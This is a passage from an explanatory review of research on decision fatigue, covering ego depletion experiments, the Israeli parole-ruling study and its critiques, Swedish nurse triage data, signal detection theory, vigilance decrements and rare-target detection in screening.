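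By the usual labels, the effect is between small and medium, though Baumeister calls it medium or large and says the result should settle the case. Someone who had done the long task would do worse than someone who had not about 59 times in 100. The result also weakens his complaint about computerized experiments, since some participants took part online.

Michael Inzlicht, who helped develop the theory that depletion is a shift in motivation, finds the result about as convincing as any in psychology. But he argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that it undermines what was distinctive about the original theory. Proponents had claimed that a few minutes of self-control used up a special resource, separate from general weariness. If the effect takes half an hour or more of hard work, he sees no reason to call it anything but mental fatigue. Baumeister now calls ego depletion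 a kind of fatigue, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis compared it to cognitive fatigue in 2016, so the two sides have moved closer together.

They still disagree about the older research. Inzlicht thinks the new result supports almost none of the more than 1,000 existing studies, including those on decision-making, because most of them used short tasks. Researchers would have to retest each claim with a longer first task and about 320 participants. He seems right, because an effect found after 40 minutes' work is no evidence that a brief series of choices between T-shirts has the same effect.

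It is also too early to conclude that task length made the difference, because the 2025 study used different tasks from the earlier projects, and the particular combination may have mattered too. Long work does not always impair performance. In the six-hour experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, the hard group's accuracy held up about as well as the easy group's, though correct answers earned money. A direct test would randomly assign people to 10, 20, 40 or 80 minutes of the same task and measure whether later performance worsened as the time increased.

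### Why fatigue is not yet a loss of judgment

A decline after 40 minutes of hard work could come from a shrinking mental resource, a growing reluctance to exert effort or a bodily state. Dang and colleagues acknowledged that their 2021 experiment provided little evidence about the cause, and finding a larger effect with the same two-task method doesn't identify it either. Offering people a large reward after the long task would be a better test.

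Asking people about their motivation has not shown why mental effort might impair later performance. In the project led by Vohs, people who had done the harder first task said they were about as keen to do well on the second as those who had done the easier one (d = 0.04). Their performance was hardly any worse either, so the result is little evidence against the theory that effort impairs performance by reducing motivation. The same questions would be more informative after a task that reliably makes people do worse on the next one.

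In the 2025 study, Radel and colleagues paired the antisaccade task with the Go-Nogo task, which also requires people to hold back an automatic response. They chose similar tasks because earlier research suggested that impairment carries over best between tasks that rely on the same mental processes. Depleting a general store of self-control should affect very different tasks as well. If 40 minutes of antisaccade trials affected only tasks like Go-Nogo, the likelier explanation would be that one particular process had tired.

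Neither task requires practical judgment. In a Go-Nogo task, a rule determines the right response to every signal, and the difficulty is following it fast enough. The nurse on the advice line might make a similar slip if she chose her usual rating before the caller had finished speaking. But she has time to notice the slip and ask another question, and she gets a pause between calls, unlike people doing a continuous task. She might also avoid all such slips and still give too little weight to a symptom. The watermelon question was closer to her work, because it can't be answered by following a rule. People did no worse on such questions after the harder writing task, but they had written for only five minutes.

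An experiment on whether decisions use up judgment would need at least three groups. One would spend an hour or more deciding difficult cases, another would do equally tiring mental work without making decisions, and a third would rest. Everyone would then judge new cases whose right answers the researchers knew. If both working groups did worse than the rested group by the same amount, the cause would be mental work in general. The first group would have to do worst before there was reason to think that deciding uses up something that other mental work does not.

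## Whether judges, doctors and nurses decide worse after many cases

Studies of courts, clinics and advice lines are more relevant to the question than letter-spotting tasks, because people there make many hard decisions in a row and the results matter. But these workplaces rarely assign cases or breaks at random, so if late decisions differ from early ones, either the person deciding or the mix of cases may have changed. Most of the dispute over these studies is about which of the two explains the difference.

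### Parole before and after lunch

The most famous result comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges in Israel made on 50 days. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and some wanted a change in its terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge ruled on about 23 disputed requests a day, at six minutes each, and took two breaks to eat, a morning snack averaging 38 minutes and a lunch averaging 57.

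At the start of each session, judges granted about 65% of requests. The share fell steadily to almost zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal. All eight judges were more lenient at the start than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, earlier prison terms, time served and whether a rehabilitation program was available. Judges also didn't seem to have a daily quota of favorable rulings, since a judge who had granted many requests was more likely to grant the next one.

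Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated rulings deplete judges' mental resources, so they fall back on the status quo and keep the prisoner in prison. Refusing does seem to be easier, since refusals took an average of 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favorable rulings. Nearly half of the refusals also set a date for another review, typically about a month later, so some of these judges were putting the decision off. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the judges' mental resources and couldn't tell whether food, rest or a better mood made the difference.

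When one of their analyses included both the number of cases a judge had heard and the minutes since the last break, only the number of cases predicted refusals. This seems to favor the idea that decisions use up a mental resource over ordinary tiredness, but the number of cases could predict the next refusal without causing it. The two measures rose together (a correlation of 0.72), and a judge who had heard many cases in a given time must have heard short ones, which were mostly refusals. Similar rulings also tended to follow one another, so a judge who had just refused several requests was more likely to refuse the next.

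### How the cases could have changed

Danziger and colleagues argue that the order of cases was as good as random. It depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the proceedings. The judge chose when to break without knowing the details of the next case.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this later in 2011, after interviewing lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their own data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. If every session ran in that order, the success rate would fall by 20 points even without fatigue, which is a substantial part of the reported drop but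 well short of all of it. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest case first.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they took legal representation into account. Chatziathanasiou (2022) finds this reply inconclusive in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, which criticizes using the parole study to argue for AI in courts. Danziger and colleagues did not report whether the trend became weaker, and they had data on the prisoners' prisons for only five of the 50 days.

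A judge who plans her time sensibly could also produce much of the pattern, as Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed with a simulation. Suppose she wants to stop after about an hour and can guess from the amount of paperwork whether the next case will take long. She won't start a long case just before lunch, and the long cases are more often the ones that deserve a favorable ruling. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favorable cases in the simulation were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favorable, the share of favorable rulings among cases that still fit would be

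0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

When a judge postpones long cases until after a break, she hears them first when she returns, which raises the success rate just after the break. Her record then looks like that of a judge whose decisions are affected by hunger, even though she has decided every case on its merits.

This explanation requires judges to have some idea of what is coming. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who can't see ahead and stops after the case that takes her past the hour. That last case is more often a long, favorable one. Danziger and colleagues had omitted the last 5% of cases in each session from their chart because there were so few, and doing the same in the simulation removed favorable rulings from the end. This omission, combined with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another, produced a drop of about 15 points.

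Glöckner concedes that time planning doesn't explain everything. In the simulation, success rates after a break reached only about 45%, and judges are unlikely to postpone a case until the next morning, when rates were also high. Time planning and the late hearing of prisoners without lawyers could together explain much of the drop, but nobody has shown how much, because the data's suppliers did not let the researchers share it.

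The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals d = 1.96, about six times the effect that Dang and colleagues found in 2025 after 30 to 40 minutes of hard laboratory tasks. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues in Nautilus that no psychological mechanism could have such a large effect. If hunger did this to people, he wrote in a passage that Chatziathanasiou quotes, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45." Yet 15 of the 16 parole board members whom Danziger and colleagues asked thought the order of cases made no difference.

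Lakens gives a good reason to think fatigue can't explain the whole pattern, but a smaller effect could still be part of it. The largest drops come from the ends of long sessions, where there were few cases. When Danziger and colleagues used only the first 80% of each session, the rate still fell by about 45 percentage points. That is a very large effect, about d = 1.1 if the rate fell from 65% to 20%.

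### Later evidence from courts

Two of the original researchers, Meier and Levav, have since analyzed more Israeli parole rulings with colleagues. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025) covers rulings from 2005 to 2008 and reports a similar but weaker pattern. The researchers accounted for legal representation in several ways, including by analyzing prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and concluded that it didn't explain the result. Eleven other recorded characteristics did not vary with the order of cases. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were mainly aiming for a certain session length. The study provides better evidence that order affected rulings than the 2011 study did, but it doesn't show that fatigue was the reason.

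Meier and colleagues also followed the prisoners until 2013, so their data can be used to test whether the later rulings were worse. They estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If so, judges who refused more requests late in a session increased the number of people who eventually returned to prison. But the estimate seems too large. It implies that if 100 prisoners got parole only because of their place in the order, about 60 fewer would return, although only 42 in 100 prisoners in the data returned. This is possible if those prisoners were at unusually high risk. The same numbers could arise if prisoners with weaker cases tended to come late, because they would be less likely to get parole and more likely to reoffend.

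Studies of other courts have not found a consistent pattern. The two judges in the Torres and Williams (2022) study described earlier set lower bail in the afternoon. If fatigue was the cause, it made them more lenient but made the Israeli judges harsher. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* reports that Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found a negligible effect of time on bail and pretrial release decisions. Andersson and colleagues also list a 2023 study of high-stakes legal decisions by Plonsky and colleagues as evidence against decision fatigue.

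### Doctors, nurses and financial analysts

There are many more studies in medicine. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, screened 14,740 records and kept 82, 72 of them quantitative studies. They found significant evidence of decision fatigue in 45% of the quantitative tests, which covered diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment.

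If decision fatigue did not exist and nothing else changed over a shift, only about 5% of tests should be statistically significant, so chance can't explain 45%. But other things do change over a shift, and large sets of records make even trivial changes significant. For example, if nurses chose a certain rating for 15.0% of 100,000 morning calls and 15.4% of 100,000 afternoon calls, the difference would be significant. A count of significant results doesn't show how large the effects were or whether tiredness caused them.

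The studies were often too weakly designed to settle the question. Maier and colleagues complain that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. Two of them, Mona Maier and Julia Allan, also reviewed the plan for the Swedish nurse study. In Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, they criticized research on the subject for having relied on looking back through existing records. They now propose defining decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones builds up. Under that definition, a nurse who asked fewer questions but rated every call correctly would still have decision fatigue, so evidence of decision fatigue would not always be evidence of worse judgment.

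Persson and colleagues (2019) found that surgeons at an orthopedic clinic booked operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last, a large change equivalent to about d = 0.54. The surgeons may have avoided the more demanding choice as they tired. But patients who don't need surgery are better off without it, so the study doesn't show that the later decisions were worse. Andersson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the surgery study, warn that clinics often schedule patients in advance and that the order may reflect unrecorded differences between patients.

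Allan and colleagues (2019) found that nurses gave more urgent ratings the longer they had gone, or the more work they had done, since their last break. Other researchers have found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day, but Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2022) found that physicians prescribed fewer painkillers on night shifts than on day shifts. Writing a prescription can be a quick way to end an appointment, and withholding one can be a way to avoid thinking about someone's pain. Fatigue can therefore explain both prescribing more and prescribing less, so neither result is much evidence for it.

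Financial forecasts avoid part of this problem because they can later be checked against a company's actual results. Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) found that as stock analysts issued more forecasts in a day, their forecasts became less accurate and were more often round numbers. This is some of the best field evidence that decisions get worse, and the number of earlier decisions seems to matter. However, analysts can choose which companies to cover first. If they leave the less important ones until last, they may put less work into those forecasts even if they aren't tired.

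Some medical studies have found no effect. According to the integrative review, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found no effect of time on emergency physicians' decisions over an eight-hour shift.

### Nurses taking the same calls at different stages of a shift

Andersson and colleagues had a better way to separate the effect of nurses' tiredness from differences between callers. On 1177 Direct, the Swedish advice line, morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and the system assigns calls to nurses in a practically random order. A caller with chest pain at half past two might reach a nurse who has worked since seven or one who has just arrived. Most nurses work both kinds of shift, so the study isn't comparing two separate groups of nurses.

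The full data covered 231,076 phone calls and 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. The main comparison used 9,648 calls from weekday afternoons. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for 0.6 hours and had taken about four. This is close to the comparison needed to test the theory that making decisions drains a limited mental resource.

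Andersson and colleagues tested the two predictions they had drawn from rational inattention, that tired nurses would give more default ratings and more urgent ones. According to the published reviews, an earlier version of their plan predicted that tired nurses would use both the highest and the lowest ratings more, and gave reasons why their calls might get either shorter or longer. The reviewers objected that some of these predictions contradicted each other. The researchers then kept the two clearer ones and treated call length as exploratory. They made these changes before they had access to the new data.

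They tested both predictions again by comparing calls before and after breaks. They looked for busy stretches in which a nurse took at least five calls before a break and five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. If a break restores something that calls use up, ratings should change after it.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that tired nurses chose their default more often. The last two columns show how many times more likely the data were if tiredness had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. The first of these columns gives the published figures, and the second gives a recalculation explained below.

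| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Published factor for no effect | Factor against a modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift vs. early | Urgency | d = 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 22 | 0.7 |
| Late in shift vs. early | Default rating | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 | 2 |
| Before break vs. after | Urgency | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 | 14 |
| Before break vs. after | Default rating | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 | 10 |

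Every published factor is above 22, more than twice what the researchers had required. Nurses approaching a break gave slightly less urgent ratings and chose their defaults slightly less often. Both differences are the opposite of what was predicted, but they could easily be due to chance.

The two Bayes factors from the overlapping shifts overstate the case against a small effect, because Andersson and colleagues compare "no effect" with a very broad alternative, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. This alternative implies a 69% chance that tiredness shifts urgency ratings by more than four points, the whole width of the scale. Almost any realistic data will fit "no effect" better than this alternative.

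The last column uses a more plausible alternative hypothesis, in which the effect goes in the predicted direction and has about a one-in-three chance of being larger than d = 0.2, the size the study was designed to detect. The break tests still favor no effect, but the data on urgency in the overlapping shifts become slightly more likely if there is a modest effect than if there is none.

The intervals are a better guide to which effects the study ruled out. The estimate of d = 0.05 would mean that a tired nurse rates one call in 14 a level higher than a fresh nurse would, and the upper end of the interval would mean about one call in seven. For default ratings, the upper end would mean about 55 defaults in 100 calls instead of 50. Effects as large as those Persson and colleagues reported for surgeons are very unlikely among these nurses, but a small effect remains possible.

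The effects in the exploratory analyses were also small. Calls were slightly longer just before a break than just after, but slightly shorter late in a shift than at its start. Tired nurses were about as likely as fresh ones to consult someone else.

### Why the time of day misleads

Before their main study, Andersson and colleagues explored pilot data of 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses from late 2019 and 2020. The ratings changed over the day in a way that looked like decision fatigue, and the researchers could easily have reported it as such. But when they compared nurses at different stages of a shift during the same hours, or before and after breaks, the evidence favored no effect by more than 45 to 1.

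The main data showed the same misleading pattern. The share of callers whom nurses told to seek care immediately rose from 14.8% at around eight in the morning to 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. On their own, these figures might suggest that tired nurses are more cautious.

The callers may have changed instead. Suppose that 1,000 people call in the morning, and 148 of them need immediate care. In the evening, when local clinics are closed, 148 callers again need immediate care, but some people with mild problems wait until the next day to call. If the number of milder callers falls from 852 to 619, the share of emergencies rises from 14.8% to 19.3%, even though the nurses judge every call as before.

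Counting calls instead of hours doesn't separate the effect of making decisions from the effect of the time of day, because a nurse's twentieth call usually comes later in the day than her fifth. In the main data, nurses seemed to give the most urgent rating more often as afternoon and night shifts went on, but not as morning shifts did. If making decisions used up judgment, the morning nurses should have shown the pattern too. Changes in who calls during the evening would explain the difference better.

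Many of the medical studies that Maier and colleagues reviewed compared appointments or decisions at different times. The Swedish data are therefore a reason to give less weight to positive results that rest on time of day alone, though they don't show that every such result is wrong. A clinic where patients arrive in random order would not have this problem.

### What the Swedish study could have missed

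Andersson and colleagues assumed that nurses were more tired after 6.5 hours of work than at the start of a shift, but did not ask them how tired they were. The assumption is reasonable, but the size of the difference is unknown. The nurses were trained specialists who had software to help them assess symptoms, most calls were short, and they had regular breaks. Those who started in the morning also had a chance to eat lunch before the afternoon comparison. The study therefore tested nurses on an ordinary, fairly well-organized shift, and its results may not apply to someone who works for ten hours without stopping.

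The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls. Allan and Maier pointed out that a nurse might spend a gap on paperwork, and the researchers adopted their recommendation to count gaps of 8 to 40 minutes instead of 8 to 60. If nurses were still working during many of these gaps, they would have been nearly as tired afterward as before, and the comparison could have missed a real benefit of rest. Allan and Maier also objected to the shift comparison, because a nurse on the afternoon shift could already have been working for hours by five o'clock. In practice, few had been, since these nurses had worked only about half an hour on average by then.

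A more serious gap is that nobody checked whether the ratings were right. Suppose a tired nurse rates five urgent callers one level too low and five mild callers one level too high. Her average urgency rating is unchanged, although she has made ten more mistakes. The researchers had predicted that tired nurses would choose their usual rating more often, so if these errors led her to choose it less often, this would count as evidence against decision fatigue in their one-sided test. Some laboratory work suggests that tired people become less consistent, a change this study was poorly suited to detect.

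The result is stronger evidence against the idea that judgment draws on a store that runs low within a normal shift than against the idea that effort feels more burdensome as the shift goes on. Nurses know that a wrong rating could kill someone, which may be reason enough to keep thinking hard even if it feels more burdensome. Andersson and colleagues add that people at work often can't choose to put in less effort, because others expect a certain standard. Decisions might still get worse in a job where mistakes seemed unimportant, even though they didn't on a medical advice line.

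### A design that could settle it

A court could remove both objections to the parole study by randomizing the order of cases and fixing in advance which ones the judge will hear before each break. Unrepresented prisoners would no longer tend to come last, and the judge couldn't postpone a long case until after lunch. If the judge still denied requests more often late in a session, their position would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need a way to tell whether the late rulings were worse or only stricter.

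An advice line could measure the quality of nurses' decisions directly by having actors phone in with prepared symptoms for which a panel of doctors had already agreed on the right rating. The nurses would know that some calls were tests but not which ones, and each case would reach some nurses early in a shift and others late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, researchers would need about 1,770 early test calls and the same number of late ones. With 174 nurses, that is about ten early and ten late calls each, spread over several months.

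Such a study would show whether nurses decide worse as a shift goes on, but not whether making decisions is the reason. Researchers could test the reason at 1177 Direct, where some nurses already split their shifts between calls and administrative tasks. As in the laboratory comparison described earlier, they would compare making decisions with equally tiring work that involves none.

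## Whether the harm comes from the number of decisions, their speed or the rarity of errors

People who decide many cases in a row often have to work fast and seldom see a case that matters. Both conditions can cause mistakes even if making decisions doesn't use up judgment. The Swedish nurses had a few minutes between calls and told roughly one caller in six to seek care immediately, so neither haste nor rarity was much of a problem for them. Many reviewers have less time or see important cases less often.

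### Two reasons for missing more

Suppose a reviewer checks insurance claims for fraud. Fraudulent claims tend to look more suspicious than honest ones, but some honest claims look odd and some frauds look ordinary. Signal detection theory represents the two kinds of claim as overlapping bell curves along a scale of suspicion. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends the theory for research on monitoring.

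Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones. Its symbol is d′ (a different quantity from the effect size d), and it equals the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The response threshold, c, is how much evidence she wants before calling a case bad. It is zero when she draws the line halfway between the curves, and higher when she is stricter. Then

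bad cases caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

good cases wrongly flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its center. The last two columns of the table assume that one claim in a hundred is fraudulent.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly flagged | False alarms per 1,000 claims | All decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
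| Fresh | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | About 160 | 84% |
| Stricter threshold | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | About 20 | 97% |
| Halved sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | About 310 | 69% |

The reviewer misses half of the fraud when she uses a stricter threshold, but far more of her decisions are right because nearly all claims are honest. If her sensitivity is halved instead, she does worse on both honest and fraudulent claims.

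Suppose her manager notices only that she used to catch 84% of frauds and now catches 69%. If her sensitivity has halved, she also wrongly flags 31% of honest claims. If she has kept her sensitivity but raised her threshold to 0.5, she wrongly flags only 7% of them. Either change could explain the drop, so the manager also has to count false alarms to tell which occurred. Only a loss of sensitivity means that she has become worse at judging claims. If she has just raised her threshold, asking her to flag more of the doubtful claims might be enough.

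### When cases come too fast

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, as they did in the experiment by Otto and Daw. A reviewer who needs three minutes to judge a claim properly can handle 20 an hour. If 30 arrive each hour, she must either spend only two minutes on each or have 80 left over at the end of an eight-hour day. She faces this choice from the start of the day, before the work could have tired her.

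How much she loses by hurrying depends on what the last minute would have told her. If every minute adds an equally informative and independent piece of evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of the time t:

d′ = 2 · √(t/3)

If a fraud reviewer keeps her threshold at zero, she catches 84% of frauds when she spends three minutes on each file, 79% with two minutes and 72% with one. Her false alarm rate rises from 16% to 21% and then 28%. These figures assume that evidence arrives evenly, which it seldom does. She loses no accuracy by moving on when a file is already obvious or is too incomplete for another minute to help.

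Working too fast can look like decision fatigue. Suppose a claims reviewer needs three minutes per claim, but 30 claims arrive each hour. If she takes the full three minutes until the backlog alarms her and then rushes, her later decisions will be worse than her earlier ones, as they would be if making decisions had worn out her judgment. But a half-hour break would add 15 claims to the backlog. She needs a limit of 20 claims an hour. A daily limit of 160 wouldn't protect her if they all came within four hours, because she would have only 90 seconds for each.

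*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where emergency radiologists produced about 26 reports an hour by day (2.3 minutes each) and 20 by night (almost three minutes each). Colleagues had to correct a smaller share of the night reports, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the slower pace left more time to think, and that rest rules, including 24 hours off before a night shift, may have helped. This is weak evidence for a rate limit, because day and night patients may differ and other studies have found more errors at night. But it does show that hours worked and pace can have opposite effects on errors.

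A fast pace may also make long periods of work more harmful. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport. Their performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when bags came at a high rate. If speed alone caused the harm, the screeners would have done badly from the start of a busy period and no worse later. The result may not hold in larger groups.

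### Watching a clock for two hours

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to care, yet they missed more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In experiments published in 1948, he had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy declined by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a long watch the vigilance decrement.

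Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. If each observation used up the same amount of a limited resource, performance should keep getting worse for the whole watch, unless people reduced their effort early to save what was left.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch could reduce or remove the decline, as could telling people how well they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The phone call's effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that only rest restores performance, and if people had simply stopped trying, we would expect urging them to help.

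Psychologists still disagree about whether watchers are overloaded or disengaged. Those who favor overload say constant watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. They point out that people find it stressful, and that performance declines more steeply when signals are hard to distinguish. People also do worse when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. Those who favor disengagement think people have as much capacity as before but turn it to other things, such as their own thoughts.

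Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested these explanations with 595 students. For nine minutes, the students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key if they saw a zero instead of a D or a backward D. All of them had ten-second pauses between the task's five blocks. During the pauses, half saw their accuracy for the last block and half saw only a countdown.

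Sensitivity fell by about 0.17 per block without feedback, or roughly 0.7 from the first block to the last, but by only 0.03 per block with feedback. Robison and colleagues argue that if watching used up a limited resource, feedback might make people try harder throughout but could not prevent the decline, because it gave them no extra rest.

This is good evidence against a store that runs down within minutes. Learning could have hidden the decline, since students who got feedback improved between the first and second blocks. But false feedback also helped in some earlier experiments, and it can't have taught anyone how to do the task. The task's length is a larger problem, because nine minutes is long enough for boredom but provides little evidence about someone who has been watching for six hours.

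Other recent work also supports the disengagement explanation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two studies in which more motivated or interested people were less distracted by their own thoughts or by other media, and kept up their performance better. They doubt that one theory will explain every decline. Mackworth urged people on without helping them, which is a reason to agree, since wanting to pay attention may not be enough to keep it from drifting.

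### Whether watchers lose sensitivity

If watching for a long time makes people less able to judge, their sensitivity should fall. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers only became stricter about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity did decline. In a 1979 review, Raja Parasuraman proposed that both could be right, because sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

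Some of those losses may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity (d′) when false alarms are very rare. Suppose a watcher catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on one ordinary event in 1,000, which gives a d′ of about 4.1. She then raises her threshold for reporting a signal, so she catches 69% of signals and raises a false alarm on one ordinary event in 6,000. Her sensitivity hasn't changed. But in a test with 75 ordinary events per block, she will probably raise no false alarms in either the early or the late blocks. The formula for d′ can't use a rate of zero, so researchers substitute a small number such as 1%. Her calculated d′ then falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

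Lapses can produce the same illusion. If our claims reviewer approves a fifth of claims without reading them, she catches 67% of frauds instead of 84%, and her false alarms fall from 16% to 13%. The formulas would put her sensitivity at 1.6 and her threshold at about 0.3, although neither has changed for the claims she reads.

Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate review, designed an experiment to avoid the problem of rare false alarms. People watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included animals without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted all the words, but when they compared only the targets with the similar animals, they found that people became stricter without losing sensitivity.

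McCarley and Yamani then used a method that varies the strength of the signals to estimate sensitivity, threshold and lapses separately. They first found that all three got worse over time. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. In 2026 McCarley and colleagues reported changes in threshold, lapses and guessing, but none in sensitivity.

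The recent evidence therefore suggests that watchers mostly become stricter about what they report or briefly stop looking. Klein and Feltmate think this evidence does not justify concluding that sensitivity never falls, and they want researchers to use better methods to repeat the older comparisons between kinds of task. Lapses are dangerous whatever causes them. More interesting work might prevent them if they come from boredom, but may not be enough if they come from sleep-like brain activity.

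Whether the signal disappears also matters. Mackworth's observers had an instant to notice each double step, whereas a claim stays on the reviewer's desk until she has finished with it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view. A reviewer whose mind wanders can reread the page if she notices the lapse and has time.

Few researchers have tested the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, in real workplaces. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 medical database entries on it but only four real-world studies before their own. In a wartime report on radar operators, detection dropped after 30 to 45 minutes. In a later study, which mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data, 16 radar operators showed no decline. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as colleagues who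 stopped after 20 minutes. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate decline, but they give little support to European rules that require baggage screeners to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

### When bad cases are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets simply because targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when they cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

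Some of this is what a sensible person would do. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible, and who thinks both kinds of mistake equally bad, should set the threshold at

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of bad cases and ln is the natural logarithm. For our reviewer, with a d′ of 2, the results are as follows.

| Bad cases | Best threshold | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly flagged |
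|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

Unlike rational inattention, this explanation does not depend on the effort of looking. When one claim in a hundred is bad, the reviewer examines every claim as carefully as before but catches only a tenth of the frauds. To keep her threshold at zero, she would have to regard a missed fraud as 99 times worse than a false alarm. That weighting may be right for a missed cancer or bomb, but it is hard to act on when almost every alarm turns out to be false.

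Rarity can also produce a decline over time that has nothing to do with tiredness. A new watcher may expect signals to be fairly common, perhaps because they were common in training. As she learns how rare they are, she becomes stricter about what she counts as one. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 experiments that strongly supported this explanation for much of the vigilance decrement. If this explanation is right, the decline should be steep at first and then level off, which is roughly what researchers find, and someone who already knows the true rate should decline less.

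People may also miss rare targets because they give up each search sooner, or because they get so used to answering "nothing there" that they respond before they have finished looking. If habit were the main cause, slowing people down should help, but it didn't when Wolfe and colleagues tried it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one of their several remedies that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. This raised false alarms as well as detections, which suggests that it mostly made people more willing to report a target.

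Mind wandering may matter more than the number of decisions, their speed or the rarity of errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people about their thoughts while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, rare targets and monotonous watches cause trouble in much the same way, and the number of decisions already made would not be the main problem in either case. But an experiment with rare targets has to run longer to include enough of them, so researchers need to separate the effect of rarity from that of a long session.

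### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Breast screening combines repetition, speed and rarity. In England, an expert typically spends about half a minute on each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Most recalls are false alarms, which cause worry and take up clinic time.

In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order. If experts find fewer cancers late in a batch, having the two work in opposite orders should help, because one would be fresh for the cases the other sees last. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of this change with 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers. The experts found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in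 opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order.

The trial makes a large decline within a batch unlikely, but a typical batch contained only 35 women and took less than half an hour. In most centers the second expert could also look up the first one's decision, though the result was the same in the 16 centers that prevented this. Over 40 cases within a batch, the share of women whom an individual expert wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%, with no measurable change in the number of cancers found.

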